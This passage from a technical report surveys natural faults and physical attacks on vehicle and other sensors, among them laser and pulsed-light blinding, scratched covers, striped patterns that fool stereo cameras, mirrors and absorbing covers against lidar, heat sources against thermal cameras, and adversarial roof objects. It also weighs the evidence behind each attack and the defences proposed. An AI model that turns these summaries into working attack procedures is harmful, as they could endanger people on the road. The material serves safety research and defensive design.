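| Camera | Visible light | Glare, darkness, dirt | Lasers, pulsed light, scratched covers, tape | Part or all of one image | Tests on several cameras |
| Stereo pair | Distance, from the offset between two images | Wrong matches on repeating patterns | Stripes and checkerboards | Both images and the distances computed from them | A test car's software triggered emergency braking |
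| Lidar | Distance, from the travel time of laser pulses | Few returns from dark or shiny surfaces | Mirrors, absorbing covers, foreign laser light, tape | Part or all of one scan | Position errors of several metres |
| Radar | Distance and speed, from radio echoes | Stray reflections | Objects that alter the echo, other transmitters | One radar | A test car failed to detect another vehicle |
| Thermal camera | Infrared radiation | Drift, low contrast | Heat sources | Often the whole image | Road tests at up to 40 km/h |
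| Motion sensors | Acceleration, rotation, magnetic field | Offset, drift | Sound, vibration, magnets | Several axes, or several sensors on one board | Sound can disturb accelerometers |
| Satellite navigation | Position, speed and time | Blocked or reflected signals | Jamming and false signals | All its outputs, on every receiver nearby | Interference in ordinary service |
| Industrial gauge | Temperature, pressure or flow | Offset, drift, stuck values | Local heat, stray magnetic fields | One channel, or more through shared wiring | Well-understood physical faults |
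| Body-worn electrode or optical sensor | Skin voltage, or light passing through blood | Poor contact | Movement, stray light | One site, or all electrodes that share a reference | Natural corruption in recordings |

### Cameras

Glare can hide an object from a camera without affecting the other sensors. *AVD* (2026) describes a remotely operated wheelchair whose cameras produced glare and blur when facing reflective and translucent material, while its lidar still registered nearby objects. This observation is qualitative, and the researchers did not count missed objects.

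Attackers can produce similar effects on purpose. *Blinded by the beam* (Solanki, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) describes a fixed laser pattern that disrupts object detection without the constant adjustment that earlier laser attacks needed. High-dynamic-range cameras merge several exposures into one picture. According to *Hacking traffic cams, DVRs, and autonomous cars with a flashlight* (Laskov, 2026), this makes them vulnerable to rapidly pulsing light, which can leave the merged picture too dark, too bright or distorted. The repeated exposures are not a reliable safeguard, because one light source can spoil them all.

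*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) tests transparent camera covers with scratches that change the distance a model estimates from the camera's images. The researchers designed the scratches using nuScenes recordings, engraved them on acrylic and glass, and filmed a white SUV beside a car park. In one test the SUV stood still while the viewing angle changed, and in the other it drove towards the cameras. Because the scratches stayed the same throughout each recording, the test is more realistic than the simulated traffic attacks, which computed new false readings for every forecast.

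The site had no lidar to measure the true distance, so the researchers compared each estimate with the one the same model made from a clean camera. This comparison shows how far the scratches moved the estimate, but not how wrong it was. Scratches that corrected an existing error could still count as a successful attack.

Tape is a simpler way to tamper with a sensor. In August 2026, researchers from Munich presented *Perspective-Shift Attacks Against Optical Perception Sensors*, which covers both lidar and cameras. In *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, Laskov (2026) explains that the attacker has to place a specific tape over the sensor. Anyone who can reach a parked car could do this, but each piece of tape affects only the sensor under it, and an inspection before driving could find it. Laskov gives no figures for the size or frequency of the errors.

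### Stereo pairs

A stereo pair estimates distance by finding the same point in two images. If the cameras are a distance B apart and have a focal length of f pixels, a point that shifts by d pixels between the images lies at a distance of

Z = f · B / d.

Suppose the focal length f is 1,000 pixels and the distance between the cameras B is 0.12 metres. A shift of 10 pixels then means the object is 12 metres away. If the object has stripes that repeat every four pixels, the software may match a stripe in one image with its neighbour in the other. The shift then appears to be either 14 pixels, which gives a distance of 8.6 metres, or 6 pixels, which gives 20 metres. The same mismatch causes a larger error when it makes the object seem farther away.

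Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, show that an attacker can control this error with simple repeating patterns. They trace the weakness to how stereo cameras sample pixels and are calibrated, which can both affect the match the software chooses. On the ZED2, a popular commercial camera, an attacker could make obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. The tests also covered a second commercial camera, two conventional matching algorithms, three neural networks and a model that combines stereo images with lidar. The neural networks had a similar weakness.

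The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made a perception system judge part of that vehicle to be closer than it was. In a driving test with real equipment, half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used self-driving framework. The tests at speeds up to 40 kilometres per hour took place in a simulator. The researchers used a controlled test site, so the result does not show how often the attack would work in traffic.

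Both cameras report the pattern correctly, and the error arises only when the software compares their images, so a check on either camera alone would find nothing wrong. Fault benchmarks that add an offset or noise to a channel also miss this kind of error, although Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, says it can happen naturally, for example with the stripes of a fence.

Existing defences did not work against the attack. Bhupathiraju and colleagues propose checking the similarity scores the software gives to possible matches. A repeating pattern produces several matches with almost equal scores, which can be a sign that the distance is unreliable.

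### Lidar

A lidar sends out a laser pulse and times its return. A pulse that comes back after 100 nanoseconds has travelled 30 metres, so the lidar records a point 15 metres away in the direction of the pulse. An attacker can create false points by sending laser pulses at the right moments, but some newer lidars vary or mark their own pulses so they can reject pulses from other sources.

This protection does not work against a mirror, because a mirror returns the lidar's own light. If a pulse hits a mirror 10 metres away and then an object 5 metres from the mirror, the pulse returns after the same 100 nanoseconds. The lidar records a point 15 metres straight ahead, behind the mirror, where there may be nothing. The mirror's surface may not appear in the scan.

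*MirrorDrift* (2026) reports a test of this effect on a modern lidar, the Hesai AT128. The researchers mounted it on an electric wheelchair, placed a full-length mirror nearby, and ran three systems that build a map and estimate their own position within it. All three made position errors of at least 3.46 metres. The drift was larger than in the simulation, so simulated results do not always exaggerate the danger. However, the test used only one arranged setting, and a car on a motorway would pass a mirror much faster than the wheelchair did.

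An attacker can also remove points from a lidar scan. *DisorientLiDAR* (2025) disrupts lidar positioning by covering objects with a material that absorbs more than 95 per cent of the laser light. The scans contained almost no points from the covered surfaces. To a model, this resembles a partial loss of data, with the rest of the scan still normal.

A second type of sensor can help expose a false object. In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), researchers fitted a thermal camera to a test car. Where the lidar reported an object that was only a reflection, the thermal camera recorded the temperature of the background. The check worked in both mirror scenarios they tried.

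Rejecting every object detected by only one sensor would be dangerous. In poor light, a lidar can detect a real obstacle that a camera misses. A reflective road sign can stand out in a camera image but return few lidar points. *Seeing is Deceiving* uses such cases to explain why disagreement between sensors is not enough to prove an attack. Treating it as proof would cause false alarms in ordinary driving.

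### Thermal cameras

A thermal camera records infrared radiation, so it can show a pedestrian in complete darkness. Its raw image may have 16,000 or more levels of intensity, but detection models usually receive a version with 256. The conversion makes each pixel's value depend on the rest of the scene.

If a scene covers a range of 25 degrees and the software spreads this range evenly over the 256 levels, each degree gets about 10 levels, and a pedestrian 10 degrees warmer than the background differs from it by about 100 levels. If a hot object widens the range to 250 degrees, the difference shrinks to about 10 levels, and the pedestrian becomes much harder to detect. Thermal cameras use methods to preserve contrast, but these can behave as if they spread the range evenly when a scene contains very different temperatures.

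In *The Heat is On*, Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues (2026) found three weaknesses in tests on three thermal cameras. One of them, loss of contrast, reduced average precision by up to 50 per cent in pedestrian detection and by 45 per cent in models that combine thermal and ordinary cameras.

The second weakness is in calibration. A thermal camera's pixels drift as it warms up, so the software recalibrates each pixel every two to five minutes. A heat source in view at that moment can cause a false correction, which gives some pixels an offset (as described in the first section) and leaves the source's shape in later images. Detection models reported nonexistent obstacles several minutes after the heat source had gone. The third weakness is in the lens and shutter assembly, where strong heat can produce ghost images.

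In road tests at up to 40 kilometres per hour, the attacks hid pedestrians in up to 100 per cent of cases and created false obstacles in up to 91 per cent. The attacker needed to know how the camera processes images but did not need access to the camera or the detection model. Heat sources already present in the environment can trigger the same weaknesses.

The researchers also changed the image processing to recognise these conditions. This reduced the loss of precision from 50 to 4 per cent and removed all the false obstacles in their outdoor tests. These results apply to attacks they already knew about, and an attacker who adapts to the new processing might do better.

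Combining a thermal camera with an ordinary one protects less against attacks at night. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026), a survey of thermal attacks, warns that a system may rely more on its thermal camera when the ordinary image is dark. A false heat source can then determine the combined result, so an attacker needs to fool only the thermal camera.

### Radar and satellite navigation

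Radar measures distance from the delay of a radio echo and speed from the change in its frequency. It works in darkness and usually works better in fog than a camera or lidar, so it is a useful backup. The best evidence in this report of an attack on real radar comes from an experiment that also deceived a camera and a lidar at the same time.

A satellite-navigation receiver compares the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites to calculate three coordinates and the error of its clock. The signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so a jammer can drown them out with noise. A spoofer can send false signals that produce a wrong position. Pilots and ships' crews have reported interference in regions such as the Baltic and the eastern Mediterranean.

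A model may receive latitude, longitude, speed and time as separate channels, but they all come from one satellite receiver, so jamming can remove all of them at once. A second receiver on the same vehicle offers little protection because the jammer reaches it too. If the system uses satellite time to align data from other sensors, jamming may also cause it to combine accurate readings from different moments. A wheel-speed sensor or a map matched to camera images gives better protection because neither depends on satellite signals.

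### Motion sensors

The accelerometers and gyroscopes in phones and wearable devices contain tiny moving parts that can resonate with sound at the right frequency. *A Hybrid Optimization Framework for Sensor-Specific Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, cites an earlier experiment in which sound disturbed accelerometers this way. It also compares types of motion sensor in a simulation.

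A simulated attacker with full knowledge of an activity classifier alters the data from one group of sensors at a time to make the classifier output a chosen activity. The data come from eight groups of sensors on three parts of the body. Attacks succeeded in 99.8 per cent of attempts on accelerometers, 96.7 to 99.0 per cent on gyroscopes and 91.0 to 95.5 per cent on magnetometers.

This is weak evidence that accelerometers are the least secure. When nearly every attack succeeds, small differences in success rate are a poor guide to which sensor is easier to attack. A smaller limit on the changes would give a clearer comparison. One table gives this limit as 0.6 for the preprint's main attack, compared with 0.2 for a simpler attack that it outperforms, so the main attack's advantage may come partly from larger changes. The preprint is also inconsistent, because its abstract ranks accelerometers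 as the most vulnerable, while its introduction describes electrical heart sensors and single-axis sensors as more vulnerable than multi-axis motion sensors.

Changes designed for one sensor worked on another in only 28 to 42 per cent of cases, which suggests that using several sensors may help. But the simulation does not account for how hard the attack would be to carry out physically. A magnet can disturb a magnetometer and sound can disturb an accelerometer, but neither can easily produce the exact sequence of false readings that the algorithm requires.

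### Industrial gauges and body-worn sensors

An industrial gauge usually measures conditions at one point, so a local fault, such as a loose thermocouple, affects a single channel. A fault in shared equipment, or an attack on it, can affect many channels at once. In the water-system experiments by Erba and colleagues, attackers could alter every sensor connected to one controller, whatever each sensor measured. A plant with many types of gauge may therefore have only a few independent sources of data.

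Movement is the main problem for sensors worn on the body. It can shift an electrode, change how hard an optical pulse sensor presses on the skin, or let in outside light. Scalp electrodes measure voltage relative to a reference electrode. If the reference comes loose, every channel that uses it changes at once, and averaging those channels does not remove the shared error.

A wrist device often has only one useful optical pulse channel. A model can use accelerometer data to detect that the wrist moved and give less weight to the disturbed pulse signal, but it cannot reconstruct the exact pulse from that data.

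### One object on a car's roof

A physical object can alter the readings of several sensors at once, whereas an attack on a single sensor leaves the others accurate. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2021) studied an object on a car's roof that changes what both the camera and the lidar of another car record. The object was meant to make the second car miss the first one or detect vehicles that did not exist.

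The object was virtual. An algorithm designed its shape and colours, and software inserted it into recorded camera images and lidar scans. The software used the same three-dimensional object for both sensors, so the changes to the images and scans were consistent. It simulated sunlight and removed any part of the object hidden behind something else, but it did not simulate shadows or reflective or transparent materials.

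The algorithm used projected gradient descent to lower the detection model's confidence in the car beneath the object and raise its confidence in false vehicles elsewhere. A single object had to work on all the cars in a dataset, so the attacker would not need to know the scene in advance. The object could extend up to 0.8 metres from its centre in each horizontal direction and 0.5 metres vertically.

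The following table shows how often, in per cent, the attack hid the car or created a false vehicle. KITTI is a public collection of recorded drives, and XENITH contains drives in North American cities.

| Detector | Object designed to deceive | KITTI | XENITH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar only | Lidar | 33.2 | 32.6 |
| Camera and lidar | Nothing (random shape and colours) | 7.6 | 9.2 |
| Camera and lidar | Lidar | 10.1 | 15.3 |
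| Camera and lidar | Camera | 28.4 | 49.6 |
| Camera and lidar | Both | 34.7 | 49.8 |

Adding a camera made the detector much more robust to objects designed to deceive the lidar, but it also gave the attacker an easier target. On XENITH, an object designed for the camera alone worked almost as well as one designed for both sensors. The attack therefore works mainly through the camera, even though the object is visible to both.

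Tu and colleagues conclude that adding camera images makes detection more vulnerable. The attack's success rate rose from 32.6 to 49.8 per cent on XENITH, which clearly supports this, but only from 33.2 to 34.7 per cent on KITTI. The objects produced from the two datasets also differed, and each worked less well on the other dataset, with success rates of 16.9 and 18.2 per cent. An attacker without similar data would probably do worse than the table suggests.

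By contrast, *What Would Trojans Do?* (2023) found that attacks on the camera alone had limited effects on vehicles with several sensors, while attacks on lidar were especially dangerous because the vehicles relied on it. Differences in how the systems combine sensor data may explain the different results. The detector of Tu and colleagues mixes features from the camera image into its three-dimensional data before it identifies objects. A system that first detects objects separately from each sensor's data can give a false camera detection less influence.

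Early mixing also explains how the object created false vehicles far away. The detector assigns image features to lidar points at the same place in the picture, but things that look close together in the picture can be far apart on the road. Because a rotating lidar scans continuously while a camera captures the scene in an instant, their data are often slightly misaligned. An error of a few pixels can attach features of the roof object to a distant lidar point.

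Adversarial training against the object reduced the attack's success on XENITH from 49.8 to 15.0 per cent. Adding layers that remove noise from the image features reduced it to 10.8 per cent and lowered average precision on clean data only from 84.6 to 84.0. The rate of hidden cars fell from 43.2 to 3.6 per cent, but the rate of false vehicles fell only from 11.8 to 7.5 per cent. Training does not correct the misalignment between the camera and the lidar, which causes some of the false vehicles.

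### Deceiving several real sensors

In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) designed shapes that a camera-lidar system fails to detect. Such an object could look like a traffic cone, according to UC Irvine (2021). The researchers tested 3D-printed objects in a miniature setting and with real vehicles. The 100 per cent collision rate they report for an industry-grade driving system comes from a simulation.

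In *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, two small, cheap objects of the same type continuously hid a vehicle from a test car that used lidar, a camera and radar. A vote among the three sensors would not have helped, because all three failed to reveal the vehicle.

This experiment violates odd-one-out fusion's assumption that only one input is false. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) proposes an attack that, in simulations, can make camera and lidar data show the same nonexistent object. Because that attack alters the data directly, it is weaker evidence of a physical threat than the test with lidar, camera and radar.

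### Why shared causes matter so much

The five thermometers show how much a common-cause failure can matter. Their median is safe unless at least three are faulty at once. If each is faulty 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, that happens about 0.001 per cent of the time.

Now suppose that a tenth of each thermometer's faults come from a shared power supply, which fails 0.1 per cent of the time and affects all five. Each thermometer is still faulty about 1 per cent of the time, but at least three are faulty at once about 0.1 per cent of the time, roughly a hundred times as often as before. A second supply would help, but adding another 20 thermometers to the same supply would hardly make a difference.

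Each sensor's failure rate doesn't show whether sensors failed separately or together, so an engineer also needs to know which ones failed at the same time. Sensors can fail together because they share wiring, a clock or a location.

### Sensor faults in service

Field studies show that faults are a normal part of operating a sensor network. *Sensor Network Data Fault Types* (Ni, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2009) compiles examples of faults from deployed networks and describes features that help identify them. *Sensor Faults* (Sharma, Golubchik and Govindan, 2010) examines four real-world datasets for sudden spikes, unusual noise and constant readings. The frequency and type of fault varied between the datasets, so a rate measured in one network may not apply to another.

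A large system can have many faulty sensors at once even if each one is rarely faulty. If each of the 862 freeway detectors in the forecasting benchmark were faulty 1 per cent of the time, an average of about nine would be faulty at any moment. If the faults were independent, the chance that all the detectors worked would be about 0.02 per cent. A certificate for two bad inputs might suit the wrist device, but in this network more than two detectors would almost always be faulty.

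The assumption that sensors fail independently is also doubtful. On the buoy mentioned in the first section, low battery voltage affected every thermistor channel. Satellite interference, a loose reference electrode and a failed controller also affect several channels at once. Many faults, such as dirt on one lens or a worn cable, are probably still local. A realistic test should therefore include both single faults and failures of whole groups of sensors.

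Ordinary surroundings can also cause errors that are hard to classify as faults or attacks. A striped fence can mislead a stereo pair, and an ordinary heat source can disturb a thermal camera, even when the sensor is undamaged and there is no attacker. The sensor may work normally again a few seconds later.

### Gaps in the records

A maintenance log contains only the faults that somebody noticed, so it may omit a sensor that sticks at a plausible value or drifts slowly with its neighbours. Automatic detectors miss faults too. If a detector finds 60 per cent of faults and records 12 real ones, about 20 have occurred. But nobody can usually calculate that percentage from field data, because the true number of faults is unknown.

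Attacks are harder to count. An operator may mistake an attack for a broken sensor, or keep it secret for commercial or security reasons. An operator may also mistake a broken sensor for an attack. In September 2025 the European Commission said that an aircraft carrying its president had lost satellite navigation because of jamming as it approached Plovdiv in Bulgaria. But the flight-tracking company Flightradar24 reported that the aircraft's transponder had indicated good signal quality from take-off to landing. The cause remained in dispute even though the tracking data was public.

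Published experiments have a different bias, because researchers choose the sensor, place and moment, and an attack that fails is less likely to become a paper. *SoK* (2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, notes that real-world testing is limited. The experiments show that certain failures are physically possible, but their success rates don't measure how often anyone attempts such attacks on public roads.

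Better logs would help with both problems. When a car brakes for an obstacle that is not there, investigators cannot tell from a record of the final decision alone whether the cause was a reflection, a striped fence, a software error or an attack. They would need the raw data from every sensor, with accurate timestamps, from before the braking began.
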